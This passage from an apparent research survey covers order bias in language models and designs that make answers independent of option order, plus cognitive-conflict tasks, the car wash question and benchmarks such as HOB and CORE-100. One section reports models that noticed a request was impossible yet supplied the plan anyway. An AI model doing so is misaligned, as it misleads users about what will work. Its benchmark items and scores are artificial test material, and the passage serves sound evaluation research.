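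The causal mask limits both the softmax and the sum to token i and the tokens before it. Developers use it because a model learning to predict the next token must not have access to that token. A positional encoding adds information about each token's position. GPT-2 adds a vector that depends on the position. Most recent models use rotary encoding (RoPE), which rotates a token's internal vectors by an angle proportional to its position, so that the score z(i, j) depends on the distance between tokens i and j. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Eliminating Position Bias of Language Models*, point out that the other operations, such as the feed-forward networks, give the same result whatever a token's position.

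Suppose a prompt asks which metal melts at the lower temperature, lists two options and ends with "Answer:". If we treat each part as one token, swapping the options has these effects:

| | Tin before lead | Lead before tin |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens that "tin" attends to | question, tin | question, lead, tin |
| Tokens that "lead" attends to | question, tin, lead | question, lead |
| Distance from "Answer:" to "tin" | 2 | 1 |
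| Distance from "Answer:" to "lead" | 1 | 2 |

The causal mask changes what the model computes for each option, and the positional encoding changes how strongly the "Answer:" token attends to that option. Removing the positional encodings alone would not be enough. *Set-LLM* (Egressy and Stühmer, 2025) cites a proof that a model can reconstruct the whole order from the causal mask.

### Why the beginning and end have more influence

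The causal mask gives more influence to the beginning of a prompt. Suppose each of three tokens attends equally to every token the mask allows. After one layer, the third token is an equal mixture of all three. After two layers, 61% of it comes from the first token, 28% from the second and 11% from itself, because the second token already contained part of the first. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025) proved in *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers* that in a network made only of attention layers, the first token's share approaches 100% as the number of layers grows, regardless of the text.

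Position encodings that favour nearby tokens work against this. One such encoding lowers the attention score by m for each token of distance. Wu and colleagues found that, in a model with t layers, this encoding gives the most influence to tokens about t/(e^m − 1) back. With 10 layers, that is about 10 tokens back when m is 0.69 and about 5 when m is 1.1. RoPE has a similar but weaker effect.

In one set of experiments, small networks had to find a matching item among eight. Deeper networks favoured early items more, even when the training data favoured no position. Accuracy dipped in the middle only when the training data favoured both the first and the last item, which suggests that data contributes to the "lost in the middle" pattern.

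In *Lost in the Middle at Birth*, Chowdhury (2026) argues that the pattern exists before any training. Wu and colleagues' theorem omits residual connections, which carry each token's running total from one layer to the next. Chowdhury includes them and finds that they preserve the last token's influence, while the mask strengthens the influence of the beginning and the middle has very little.

Herasimchyk, Labryga and colleagues (2026), in *A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers*, let the balance between the two vary from layer to layer:

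R = (1 − λ) I + λ A

A holds the attention weights, I leaves every token unchanged, and λ is the relative strength of attention in that layer. Multiplying the R of all layers gives each token's predicted influence on the final position. In 30 combinations of models and datasets, the average distance between predicted and measured influence was 0.09, compared with 0.62 for the attention-only theory. The theory doesn't predict how accurately a model answers, and recent large models use information in the middle of the input fairly well.

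### Permutation invariance

Let c be the fixed part of the prompt, let s₁ to sₙ be the segments whose order should not matter, and let f be the probabilities the model gives to the next token. The model is permutation invariant for these segments if, for every reordering π,

f(c; s_π(1), …, s_π(n)) = f(c; s₁, …, sₙ)

To prove that a whole network ignores the order of segments, it is enough to check a single layer. If X lists the tokens' values and P moves whole segments to new places, the layer F must satisfy F(PX) = P F(X). This property, called equivariance, means that moving a segment moves its results without changing them. If every layer has it, the results for "Answer:" cannot change, because that token never moves.

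### Set-Based Prompting

McIlroy-Young, Olson and colleagues (2024), in *Order-Independence Without Fine Tuning*, make two changes when the model runs and leave its weights alone. They remove attention between different segments, and they number the tokens of every segment from the same starting position. The text after the segments continues from the end of the longest one and attends to all of them. In the metals example, this gives:

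| Token | Position | Attends to |
|---|---|---|
| question | 1 | question |
| tin | 2 | question, tin |
| lead | 2 | question, lead |
| Answer: | 3 | question, tin, lead, Answer: |

Swapping tin and lead in the prompt doesn't change this table, so each token in the first layer adds up the same values with the same weights as before. Each later layer then starts from identical values and follows the same rules. The final result at "Answer:" is therefore the same in both orders, as invariance requires.

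McIlroy-Young and colleagues tested Set-Based Prompting on eight models from the GPT-2, Llama 2, Llama 3 and Mistral families. On CommonsenseQA, a set of everyday-knowledge questions, they compared it with ordinary prompting, with the answer options in normal and reversed order. For seven models, accuracy with Set-Based Prompting was between the share of questions the model got right in both ordinary runs and the share it got right in at least one. This is a lenient standard, because the accuracy of each ordinary run is always in that range. On MMLU, they ran some of the models with ordinary prompting in all 24 orders of the answer options. The Llama 2 models did about as well with Set-Based Prompting as in a typical order, or better, but Llama 3 did as badly as in its worst order.

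Newer models do worse still with Set-Based Prompting. In *Prism-1*, Teng, Huang and colleagues (2026) applied it to Gemma 4 12B and Qwen3-8B on five sets of questions, and the models averaged 48.1% and 50.9% accuracy. With ordinary prompts they reached 80.4% and 77.9%, but only after training on similar questions, so the gap overstates how much the design reduces accuracy. Gemma's accuracy with Set-Based Prompting was 78.4% on a set with three to six options and 25.3% on bank customers' messages with 20 possible categories.

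McIlroy-Young and colleagues suggest three reasons for the losses. The model does less computation, it cannot interpret one option in light of another, and "Answer:" attends to several tokens with the same position, which never happens in training. The results for Llama 3 support the last reason. Its instruction-tuned version did much better than the base model on ordinary prompts, at least when a correct answer under either of two orders counted, but hardly any better with Set-Based Prompting. The design slightly reduces computation because the mask removes some pairs of tokens.

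### PINE

Wang and colleagues keep the options connected. Their method, PINE, also needs no training, and it replaces the order in the prompt with one that the model computes:

1. Every segment attends to every other segment, while the causal mask still applies within each one.
2. When the model processes a segment, that segment takes the last position, because in training a token always came after the tokens it attended to.
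3. The other segments take earlier positions according to their importance, with the most important one nearest. Importance is the total attention that one segment gives another, computed without positional encodings and divided by the second segment's length.
4. The model repeats this in every layer and attention head, and also for each token after the segments.

In the metals example, tin has position 3 and lead has position 2 when the model processes tin. They swap positions when it processes lead. When it processes "Answer:", the more important metal has position 3. None of these steps uses the original order, so the layer-by-layer argument for Set-Based Prompting also applies here.

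Wang and colleagues tested PINE on RewardBench, where a model picks the better of two responses. The table gives accuracy on the reasoning questions. The column of averages is calculated from the two columns before it.

| Model | Better response first | Better response second | Average of the two | Shuffled | PINE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 80.3% | 66.0% | 73.2% | 65.3% | 73.4% |
| Llama-3-70B | 87.8% | 80.3% | 84.1% | 78.9% | 87.6% |
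| Qwen1.5-110B | 90.0% | 73.0% | 81.5% | 78.0% | 86.2% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 93.7% | 76.0% | 84.9% | 85.5% | 91.3% |

Most of the reported gains are 8 to 10 points, measured against the score for the shuffled order. Each shuffled pair is in one of the two fixed orders, so the shuffled score should be close to the average of the two fixed-order scores, but for both Llama models it is lower than either. Measured against that average, the gain for Llama-3-8B nearly disappears and the gain for Llama-3-70B falls from 8.7 points to about 3.5. Qwen2.5-72B still gains more than 6 points.

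Letting the responses attend to each other seems to help in this task. An older method that separates the segments and gives them shared positions, much like Set-Based Prompting, scored only 56.5% with Llama-3-8B. When Llama-3-70B had to find an answer among documents, PINE was 1.2 points better than ordinary processing with 10 documents and 2.0 points worse with 20. PINE took about twice as long as ordinary processing on RewardBench and eight times as long with 20 documents, although Wang and colleagues had not optimised their code.

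In *RoToR*, Yoon, Ahn and colleagues (2025) found that PINE can lose its invariance in practice. Its importance scores are so close together that 16-bit arithmetic often rounds two of them to the same number, and the original order may then decide the tie. Their method, RoToR, sorts the segments once, for example alphabetically, and rotates the list so that the segment being processed comes last. If the sorted list is A, B, C, the model processes B as if the order were C, A, B. RoToR is faster than PINE and, in their tests, more accurate.

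Sorting the options alphabetically makes the answer independent of the order the user chose, but the answer can still depend on the sorting rule, which is arbitrary. When Teng and colleagues sorted the options in ordinary prompts, switching from A-to-Z to Z-to-A order changed 7.2% of Gemma's answers and 8.5% of Qwen's.

### Set-LLM

Egressy and Stühmer change the model in four steps and then train it to work in its new form:

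1. They remove the positional encodings.
2. They replace the causal mask with one that lets all tokens in the prompt attend to each other in both directions. The model still generates its answer from left to right.
3. They restore the positions, but number every option from the same starting point.
4. They remove attention between different options.

After the first two steps, the model treats the prompt as an unordered bag of words. The third step restores word order within each option, but this is not enough. Suppose one prompt contains the statements "Paris is great" and "London is awful", and another contains "Paris is awful" and "London is great". Both prompts have the same words at the same positions, so the model could not tell which city the writer likes. The fourth step solves this by letting "great" attend only to the city in its own statement.

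Unlike in Set-Based Prompting, the question also attends to the options. In later layers, the options attend to the question, so they can influence each other through it.

The training starts with about 10,000 general instructions and continues with questions from the benchmark. It uses LoRA, which trains a small number of added weights. The ordinary models in the table had the same training. The results are for ARC, the set of science questions on which order mattered most.

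| Model | Ordinary, average over orders | Ordinary, right in every order | Vote over all orders | Set-LLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B | 56.3% | 26.9% | 60.2% | 65.0% |
| Gemma 7B | 83.5% | 64.3% | 85.6% | 83.5% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 53.6% | 21.9% | 57.2% | 59.3% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 74.2% | 53.1% | 76.4% | 75.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 83.0% | 64.5% | 85.3% | 84.1% |

Across all four datasets, Set-LLM beat the ordinary model's average in 18 of 20 comparisons and beat the vote in 16. Three of its four losses to the vote are in this table, all with the larger models. But voting is much slower. With Gemma 2B, the ARC test took 358 seconds for the ordinary model, 365 for Set-LLM and 8,621 for the vote. Set-LLM has to run in 32-bit arithmetic, because rounding differences can otherwise add up from layer to layer and break the invariance. This makes it slower than a model that runs at lower precision.

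Egressy and Stühmer also trained Gemma 2B on one dataset at a time and tested it on the other three. Set-LLM did best in 10 of these 12 tests, but all four datasets contain short multiple-choice questions. Teng and colleagues rebuilt the design on newer models and used a more varied test that was not in the training data. With Gemma 4 12B, the design scored 68.7%, compared with 84.9% for ordinary prompts with the same training. With Qwen3-8B, the scores were 65.5% and 77.9%.

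They attribute much of this loss to the two-way attention, which changes what every layer computes. Before training, models with two-way attention answered 23% (Gemma) and 20% (Qwen) of their validation questions correctly, compared with 68% for models that read each option separately from left to right. Training recovered the lost accuracy on familiar tasks but not on tasks that relied on the model's earlier knowledge.

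### Reading each option separately

Two designs from October 2026 keep the usual left-to-right reading and never combine the text of different options. Both are for models that choose from a list without writing any reasoning. In Prism-1, by Teng and colleagues, the shared context asks whether the following candidate is the correct answer. Each option then forms its own block, which starts at the same position as the others and attends only to the context and itself. The model scores each option separately, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

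score = log P(yes) − log P(no)

If the model gives "yes" a probability of 0.8 and "no" 0.2 for tin, the odds for tin are 0.8/0.2, or 4. If it gives "yes" 0.4 and "no" 0.6 for lead, the odds for lead are 0.4/0.6, or about 0.67. The final probability of tin is then 4/4.67, or about 86%.

After training, Prism-1 averaged 79.5% accuracy with Gemma and 78.0% with Qwen, about the same as ordinary prompts. One shuffle changed none of its answers, but changed 7.1% of the ordinary Gemma model's answers and 7.4% of the ordinary Qwen model's. Prism-1 also processed fewer tokens, 221 instead of 282 for a typical bank message with 20 categories. Without training, however, it answered only about 30% of the validation questions correctly. On the test absent from the training data, the trained version was about 4 points less accurate than ordinary prompts.

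Amit (2026), in *Permutation-Robust Decision Modeling with Candidate-Independent Block-Causal Attention*, tested a similar design on three small models. Reordering the options changed 8.3% of answers in the ordinary Gemma 3 1B and 0.1% in the redesigned version. The figures fell from 18.2% to 1.2% for Qwen3 1.7B and from 7.2% to 0.7% for Qwen3 4B. Accuracy rose by 0.3 to 3.1 points on questions like those in training and changed by less than a point on others. The remaining order effects may come from rounding in the models' 16-bit arithmetic.

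Amit also made each change separately in Gemma 3 1B. Removing attention between the options reduced the share of changed answers to 3.8%, while giving the options shared positions raised it to 12.2%. McIlroy-Young and colleagues also found that removing attention between options mattered more than sharing positions, so a design that changes only the positions could make a model more sensitive to order.

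Separate reading suits tasks in which each option can be right or wrong on its own, such as choosing a category for a message. Teng and colleagues added a limited connection between the options and found almost no change in accuracy on their tasks. Separate reading seems less suited to comparing nearly identical texts. Ebadian and colleagues found losses there, although their models had no special training for separate scoring.

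### What the guarantee covers

Permutation invariance concerns only the order of the segments the user has marked. The formal definition doesn't limit how much the fixed text c affects the answer. If c contains "The slot machine stopped on 79", an invariant model can still shift its answer towards 79, by the same amount in every order. The same applies to a user's remark that the capital of Australia is Sydney, or to the familiar wording of the car wash question. Invariance doesn't make an answer correct either, since a model that always chose the longest option would satisfy the definition.

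A cue can also be inside one of the segments. Teng and colleagues added an option stating that a particular wrong option was correct. With the most effective wording and position, the added option moved 55% of Gemma's answers to the named option under Set-Based Prompting and 23% under Set-LLM. Both designs produce the answer from tokens that attend to all the options, so one option's text can affect the choice between the others. The added option moved none of Prism-1's answers, because each of Prism-1's scores depends on a single option. But a misleading statement in the shared context could still affect every score.

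Set-Based Prompting requires a user or a program to decide which parts of the prompt form a set, and to add special markers for its start, its end and the breaks between segments. If a user marks the steps of a recipe this way, the model loses information it needs about their order. The same happens with search results ranked by relevance. McIlroy-Young and colleagues found that numbering the options improved accuracy, but numbering also puts order back into the prompt, which removes the guarantee that order won't affect the output.

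Some sets contain an option that refers to the others, such as "None of the above". For these, Yoon and colleagues run both the ordinary model and the invariant one, add 0.2 to the ordinary model's probability, and take the answer with the higher probability. The combined system can handle such options better, but it is not strictly invariant, because the ordinary model's answer may still depend on the order.

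## Default answers that reasoning has to override

A default answer comes from a habit the model learned in training, and the question itself triggers that habit. Researchers therefore can't measure its effect by deleting something from the prompt and comparing the answers, as they can with an anchor or a user's guess. They usually compare the question with a similar one for which the habit gives the right answer.

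In three kinds of task, the model's habitual answer conflicts with the correct one. In an interference task, such as the Stroop task, the instructions specify which feature of a stimulus to report, but another feature suggests a different answer. In the bat-and-ball problem, a quick calculation gives an intuitive but wrong answer, and the text contains everything needed to find the mistake. In the car wash question, a prominent fact (the short distance) suggests an answer that fails because of an unstated requirement.

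### Stroop, flanker and go/no-go tasks

*CogBattery* (Hou, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) gave text versions of 13 psychological tasks to 54 open-weight models. In the Stroop task, each item contained a colour word and a label for its ink colour, and the model had to give the label. Average accuracy was 92.6% when the two matched and 55.5% when they conflicted. In the original study, where people saw real coloured words, accuracy fell only from 97.6% to 92.5%.

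The models answered with the word itself on 37.6% of the conflicting items, compared with 4.2% for people. These answers made up about 84% of the models' errors. If the models had been guessing, their errors would have included many other colours.

Interference was much weaker in the nine models with at least 27 billion parameters. Across all 54 models, the conflict raised the error rate by 32 percentage points more than it did in people. In the nine largest, the difference was 4.3 points (95% interval −3.1 to 14.2), and only three showed more interference than people. None of the nine was a thinking model, so a model can overcome most of this interference without writing any reasoning. However, the trend with size was not statistically reliable across all 54 models.

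In the flanker task, participants report the direction of a central arrow while the arrows around it point the same way or the opposite way. Conflicting arrows raised the error rate by 12.5 percentage points in the 54 models and by 5.9 in people, a difference that could be due to chance. But only 18 of the models did better than guessing when all the arrows matched, and a model that is already guessing cannot get much worse. In those 18 models, conflicting arrows raised the error rate by 31.9 points more than in people.

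de Langis, Park and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for Robust Cognitive Evaluation of LLMs*, used letters instead of arrows. Six models had to answer "A" if the central letter was X or C, and "L" if it was B or V. They were almost perfect on strings such as XXCXX, where all the letters call for the same answer, but only 40% to 60% accurate on strings such as BBCBB. People score 93% to 96% on conflicting strings.

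On the conflicting strings, a model that always followed the outer letters would score 0%, and one that guessed would score about 50%. The models' scores are closer to 50%. De Langis and colleagues suggest that the models may have trouble with the idea of a centre. One possible reason is that a token can contain several letters, so a model has to work out which letter is in the middle. The 18 models that passed the matching items in CogBattery may have had the same trouble, since a model can pass those items by reading any of the arrows.

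In the go/no-go task, participants press a key for one colour and do nothing for any other. People wrongly pressed the key on 21.4% of the no-go items and the models did so on 25.4%, but the nine largest models never made this error.

### What an untimed text version measures

People find these tasks hard mainly because they have to respond quickly. In flanker experiments they typically answer within 300 to 500 milliseconds, and researchers mostly study how much the conflict slows them down. The text versions have no deadline and no key to press, so the perfect go/no-go scores do not show that large models control their responses better than people do. de Langis and colleagues tried to make the comparison fairer by leaving out thinking models and not asking for a chain of thought, which prevents long deliberation but doesn't recreate the habit of pressing a key quickly.

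The Stroop task normally creates a conflict between reading a word and naming its ink colour. In CogBattery's text version, the ink colour is also given as a word, so the task becomes choosing between two words according to an instruction. Hou and colleagues did not test people on the text versions, so the gap between models and people partly reflects a difference between the tasks.

Teker, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Competition and Its Representational Origins in Vision–Language Models*, ran a version closer to the original Stroop test, using 100 images of coloured words. In 90 of them, the ink was a different colour from the one the word named. They tested CLIP, a model that matches images with captions. On the conflicting images, CLIP chose the caption with the right word 97.8% of the time and the caption with the right ink colour about 20% of the time. When the researchers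 scrambled the letters so they no longer spelled a colour, about 78% of its choices matched the ink. This suggests that CLIP could usually detect the ink colour, but that a colour word interfered.

Teker and colleagues also changed CLIP's internal representation of the images. Changes related to the word reliably shifted its choice of caption, while changes related to the ink colour had much less effect. Some of the interference may therefore arise before CLIP compares any captions, because it represents words more strongly than colours.

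The wording of the question can affect accuracy as much as the conflict between the word and its ink colour. Qwen2-VL-7B, which writes its answers, named the right ink colour on 60% of the conflicting images after a short question, but on 31% when the prompt also included an instruction to ignore the word. Across nine other wordings, accuracy ranged from 24% to 97%. These are small models by current standards, so the results may not hold for newer ones.

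### Intuitive but wrong solutions

The bat-and-ball problem is part of the Cognitive Reflection Test, a set of questions that each have an attractive wrong answer. *Human-Like Intuitive Behavior and Reasoning Biases Emerged in Language Models* (Hagendorff and Fabi, 2023) found that GPT-3 made the same intuitive errors as people, while ChatGPT and GPT-4 mostly avoided them.

*Code Owns the Simulation, Jev Owns the Evaluation* (Yang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) compares figures from that line of work with its own results for Jev, a model that gives a probability for each listed option without writing any reasoning. All results are for the same 150 questions. The last column is the remainder after the other two.

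| | Correct | Intuitive error | Other |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 38% | 55% | 7% |
| GPT-3 | 5% | 80% | 15% |
| ChatGPT with GPT-3.5 | 59% | 15% | 26% |
| ChatGPT with GPT-4 | 96% | 0% | 4% |
| Jev (multiple choice) | 99% | 1% | 0% |

GPT-3 gave the intuitive answer more often than people did. GPT-3.5 gave it much less often but still got 41% of the questions wrong, mostly by making other mistakes.

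Jev's result shows that a model can reject an intuitive answer without writing any reasoning. Jev might have done so by avoiding any answer that looked intuitive, so Yang and colleagues also tested versions without the trap. In the bat-and-ball problem, for example, the bat might cost $1, which makes ten cents the right price for the ball. Jev chose the right answer on 96% of these versions.

The comparison with people is less fair because Jev chose from four options, while people and the older models had to produce an answer. Checking that a five-cent ball and a $1.05 bat cost $1.10 together is easier than finding the five cents. The questions have also been public since 2023, so newer models may have trained on them.

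A model's preference for the intuitive answer can come and go during training. *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* (Wen, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested saved copies of OLMo3 models from different points in their first stage of training, comparing the probabilities of the right and intuitive answers on 200 variants of each reflection problem. After enough training, the 32-billion-parameter model switched back and forth between the two answers. The 7-billion-parameter model mostly preferred the intuitive answer on the bat-and-ball and lily pad problems. In the lily pad problem, a patch doubles in size every day and covers a lake in 48 days, and the question is when it covered half the lake. The right answer is 47 days, and the intuitive answer is 24.

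The switches could be abrupt. In a related test, the prompt contained three sums whose answers were 1, 2 and 3, followed by 68 − 60. A model that continues the pattern answers 4 instead of 8. On problems like this, the larger OLMo3 model scored 81% after 2.17 trillion tokens of training, 0% after 2.19 trillion and 81.7% after 2.21 trillion.

Ordinary noise is unlikely to explain the switches, because the model's scores on common benchmarks stayed stable and one more training step changed almost nothing. Wen and colleagues suggest that general methods and shallow patterns compete for the model's limited capacity, and that the most recent training data may determine which prevails. They describe the switches as moves between fast and slow thinking, but the model wrote no reasoning before either answer, so the test measures only which answer it preferred and not how much it deliberated. A copy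 that followed a shallow pattern on one set of questions often did not on another, which is evidence against a single switch for the whole model.

Success on classic puzzles doesn't carry over to questions with an unstated requirement. In *BrainBench*, Tang (2026) asked eight Claude and GPT models 100 brainteasers in 20 categories. They averaged 95% on growth problems like the lily pads, but 40% on problems in which an object has to travel with the user, such as whether to walk or sail to a dock that repairs boats. Tang suggests that the models' training data included many growth puzzles. Each category has only five questions, so these averages are rough. Extended thinking raised overall accuracy by only about 3 points and lowered it in some categories.

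### The car wash question

The car wash question comes from a Mastodon user, who put it to Perplexity, ChatGPT, Claude and Mistral in February 2026. All four recommended walking. *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality* (2026) describes the debate that followed on Hacker News, where the post drew 943 comments. Some commenters discussed the frame problem, a classic AI problem of identifying which unstated facts matter.

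A few days later, Wunderlich's *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models* reported a larger test by Opper, a company that sells access to models. Each model had to choose "walk" or "drive" and give a reason. Only 11 of the 53 chose driving, the correct answer, on the first attempt. Each model then had ten more attempts. Five were right every time and 33 were never right. Another company put the same choice to 10,000 people, and 71.5% chose driving.

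Some models gave the right answer for the wrong reason. Perplexity's Sonar first recommended driving, on the grounds that producing the food to replace the calories burned by walking would pollute more than the drive. It repeated this argument in all ten later attempts but recommended walking each time. Claude Sonnet 4.5 mentioned that the car might have to go through the wash but still recommended walking.

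Later results are mixed. In Opper's *I Want to Wash My Car*, an undated poll of 35 models, 22 chose walking and 12 chose driving. In Opper's *AI Roundtable Poll*, Claude Opus 4.8 chose driving and explained that the car had to be at the car wash. This was a single answer, and a newer model may have learned the solution from discussions of the original post.

### How distance and the requirement combine

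In *The Model Says Walk*, the researchers measured how strongly seven open-weight models preferred walking. They added the word "Final:" at the start of the model's reply, so that it had to answer immediately, and calculated

s = log P(walk) − log P(drive)

A positive score means the model prefers walking. With the car wash 100 metres away, six of the seven models preferred walking in all six wordings of the question. Their average scores ranged from 2.2, or odds of about 9 to 1, to 13.8, or about a million to 1. The seventh, GPT-OSS-120B, averaged −2.4, or about 11 to 1 in favour of driving.

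The researchers then varied the distance in 14 steps from 10 metres to 100 kilometres. For comparison, they asked about a coffee shop at the same distances, where walking makes sense if the shop is near. If the requirement to bring the car settled the matter, the car wash score would be negative at every distance and the curve would be flat. If the requirement were only one influence among others, the car wash curve would follow the coffee shop curve at a lower level:

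s(car wash, d) ≈ s(coffee shop, d) + δ

d is the distance and δ is the effect of the requirement, which is negative if it favours driving. The requirement lowered the curve but did not flatten it. In every model, the two curves had similar shapes, with correlations between 0.80 and 0.97.

| Model | Coffee shop score at 10 m | Car wash score at 10 m | Average shift (δ) | First tested distance at which the model drives to the car wash |
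|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 26.7 | 12.8 | −10.1 | 1 km |
| Qwen3-8B | 13.8 | 5.0 | −4.9 | 200 m |
| Qwen3-14B | 17.8 | 11.8 | −7.1 | 500 m |
| Qwen3-32B | 8.4 | 4.9 | −2.9 | 2 km |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 6.1 | 2.4 | −2.4 | 1 km |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 4.6 | 2.7 | −2.0 | 3 km |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.9 | −2.1 | −2.5 | 10 m |

GPT-OSS-120B was the only model that got the answer right, though the requirement shifted it about as much as it shifted Qwen3.5-27B. GPT-OSS-120B hardly preferred walking even to a coffee shop 10 metres away, so a modest shift was enough to change its answer. Qwen3-4B shifted by far the most, but it preferred walking so strongly that it chose driving only at distances of one kilometre or more.

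The shift varies somewhat with distance. For Qwen3-8B, the gap between the two curves is 8.8 at 10 metres but averages 4.9, so the requirement also flattens that model's curve somewhat. A high correlation cannot rule this out, because two curves can be highly correlated even if one is much flatter.

The shift also doesn't prove that the models inferred anything about the car, because the car wash prompts mention a car and the coffee shop prompts don't, which could make "drive" more likely by association. The researchers also hid or replaced parts of the car wash question. Changing the distance moved every model towards driving, while changing the goal had smaller effects that didn't consistently favour either answer. If the models had inferred from the goal that the car was needed, removing the goal should have favoured walking. This evidence is only suggestive, because the results depended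 heavily on the replacement text.

The models also had no chance to reason before answering. But when Wunderlich asked GPT-OSS-120B for a reason as well as an answer, it chose driving in only one of ten attempts. The wording and distance also differed, so the model's success in the distance test may not hold for other versions of the question.

### Which requirements models miss

To see how common the problem is, the researchers built the Heuristic Override Benchmark (HOB), which has 500 prompts. In 142 of them, an attractive option fails because of an unstated requirement. Fourteen models answered each prompt ten times, and one of them, Qwen3-32B, also graded all the answers. The grader agreed with two human annotators on 89.7% of a sample. Average accuracy on the 142 prompts was 84.2%, but it varied with the kind of requirement:

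| Requirement | Example of a problem | Average accuracy | Lowest and highest model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Presence | The car is not at the car wash | 61.5% | 29.4%, 91.1% |
| Capability | A person on foot cannot carry a sofa | 91.0% | 70.0%, 100% |
| Validity | The car has a flat tyre | 93.3% | 84.1%, 96.9% |
| Scope | The petrol station does not repair tyres | 83.9% | 73.9%, 92.6% |
| Procedure | The shop is closed | 81.7% | 72.9%, 90.0% |

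Presence was the hardest category for 12 of the 14 models. GPT-5.4 scored 60.6% on it, DeepSeek R1, a thinking model, scored 57.8%, and GPT-OSS-120B scored 31.7%. Claude Opus 4.6 was right in all ten of Wunderlich's repeated attempts at the original car wash question but scored 80.6% on presence, so a model's answer to that question is a poor guide to how well it handles similar ones.

Part of the gap may come from the cues that accompany presence requirements. The benchmark pairs these requirements only with nearby places or quick methods, never with low prices. Models averaged 74.0% on questions with nearby places, the hardest type of cue, and 83.3% to 91.2% on questions with other cues. In a distance-style test with a cheap shop that couldn't do the job, five of six models chose the suitable shop at every price.

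Across 19 scenarios with three versions each, accuracy was also higher with a weak cue (84.3%) than with a strong one (70.0%). In the car wash scenario, the car wash is 50 metres from the user's front door in the strong version and two miles away in the weak one. But most people would drive two miles anyway, so the model can get the weak version right without considering where the car has to be.

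A model that always prefers the more cautious option could also score well on these prompts. When the researchers removed the requirement from the prompts, average accuracy was 73.9%. They built a paired test, CORE-100, to distinguish a preference for caution from a response to the requirement.

### Noticing the problem and going ahead anyway

*Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* (Wu, Xue and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models on 1,145 requests for plans that cannot work, such as carrying water with a slotted spoon. The requests include numbers that encourage the model to calculate. To pass, a model has to identify the problem and refuse to supply the plan. Claude Opus 4.7 scored highest, at 54.8%, followed by GPT-5.5 at 45.5%. Eight of the 12 models scored below 30%, and scores were lower on requests with more numbers.

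These scores are lower than those on HOB partly because Wu and colleagues rewrote each request to hide the problem better and kept versions on which a strong model had failed. The scores therefore don't show how often models make such mistakes in ordinary use.

Many replies mentioned the problem and supplied the plan anyway. GLM-5.1 did this on 44.0% of the requests. The study reports that the model complied 86.2% of the time after recognising a problem, but this figure excludes requests it recognised as impossible and refused. Including them lowers the rate to about 56%, based on the published percentages.

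Wu and colleagues followed up on such replies from four models by dropping the original request and asking about the underlying fact on its own. The models were right in more than 90% of cases. Wu and colleagues conclude that the request had suppressed knowledge the models already had. But the test covers only replies in which a model had already mentioned the problem. Claude Opus 4.6 gave such replies to 13.2% of all the requests. It failed another 41.1% in other ways, and those failures might still reflect missing knowledge.

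Yang and colleagues tested more directly whether a model acts on its own predictions. Jev played simple games in which the best move depended on the opponent's move. When asked only to predict the opponent's move, it was right 90% of the time. But in games where the most obvious move was a mistake, it chose the best move only 33% of the time, and it did no better in the games where its prediction was right. When the researchers added its own prediction to the prompt, its success rate rose to 94%.

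Jev made a similar mistake in a text game about household chores. When told to put a clean knife in a drawer, it took an unwashed knife straight there. It was 99% accurate when the correct command mentioned something from the task, but 36% accurate when the commands that did so were wrong. Jev writes no reasoning, so other models might do better by working out the missing step first.

### Missing knowledge, weak inhibition or a reasonable reading?

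Models probably don't get the car wash question wrong because they lack knowledge. Claude Sonnet 4.5 mentioned the relevant fact before it rejected driving. *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026) reports that Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose driving in all 100 trials with a structured prompt, but in at most 30% of trials when the same structure was part of a long production prompt. If the model lacked the fact, its answers could not have depended so much on the surrounding text.

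Weak inhibition fits the Stroop results better than the car wash results. A person or model needs some indication that a response is wrong in order to inhibit it. The Stroop instructions provide one, but the car wash question includes no instruction to disregard the distance. The distance test instead suggests that the distance and the requirement compete, and that the stronger influence determines the answer.

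There is also little evidence that models have a general ability to inhibit responses. Hou and colleagues grouped their tasks by the mental ability that psychologists associate with them, putting Stroop, flanker and go/no-go under cognitive control. They used scores on some tasks to predict scores on others in the same group. About 15% of random groupings predicted scores at least as well. A good Stroop score is therefore weak evidence that a model will notice a hidden requirement, though this result doesn't rule out a shared ability.

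The third possibility is that "walk" is a reasonable answer to an odd question. People rarely ask whether to walk or drive unless both are possible, so a listener might assume that the car is already at the car wash. More than a quarter of the 10,000 people chose walking. Even after a rewrite, a version of the question also failed the human checks for CORE-100, which covered whether raters agreed on the answer, how confident they were and how natural the wording was. So the original question is weaker evidence of a reasoning failure than its popularity suggests.

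An odd reading cannot explain the wider pattern, though. At least four of five raters agreed on an answer to each scenario that passed the CORE-100 checks, and models still missed presence requirements more often than other requirements. The reasons models gave Wunderlich for walking were also mostly about saving time and fuel, not about the car already being there. Adding "My car is parked at home" to the question would test the two explanations more directly, because it would rule out the charitable reading but the model would still have to work out that the car needs to make the trip.

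## How to tell a reasoned answer from a cued one

One model may recommend driving to the car wash because the car has to be there to be washed. Another may recommend driving whenever someone asks whether to walk or drive, because driving seems the safer advice. Both would answer every question correctly on a test with only questions like this one. To tell them apart, we have to change the fact that makes driving necessary. If the user only wants to buy a gift card at the car wash, the first model switches to walking, while the second still recommends driving.

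### Pairs that differ in one fact

*The Model Says Walk* turns this idea into CORE-100, a benchmark of 100 pairs of everyday questions. Each question offers an easy action and a more cautious one. In the first question of each pair, an unstated requirement rules out the easy action. In the second, a small edit removes the requirement and makes the easy action the better choice. One edit replaces "couch" with "lamp", because a person can carry a lamp but not a couch.

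The edits had to be small, or a model might react to some other difference between the versions. The two versions differ in length by at most two words and are at least 80% similar when compared character by character. The researchers checked 100 rewritten prompts from HOB, their larger benchmark, and only four met both conditions.

Claude helped draft the scenarios, and people decided which ones to keep. Five annotators judged each version of 141 candidate scenarios. A scenario passed only if at least four of the five preferred the intended action in each version and two auditors agreed that the versions differed only in the intended fact. The researchers fixed the scenarios before testing any model on them. However, they lowered their planned threshold for natural wording because the original one would have excluded every scenario that met the other criteria.

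Ten models then chose between the two actions, seven times per version. The researchers scored them with two measures:

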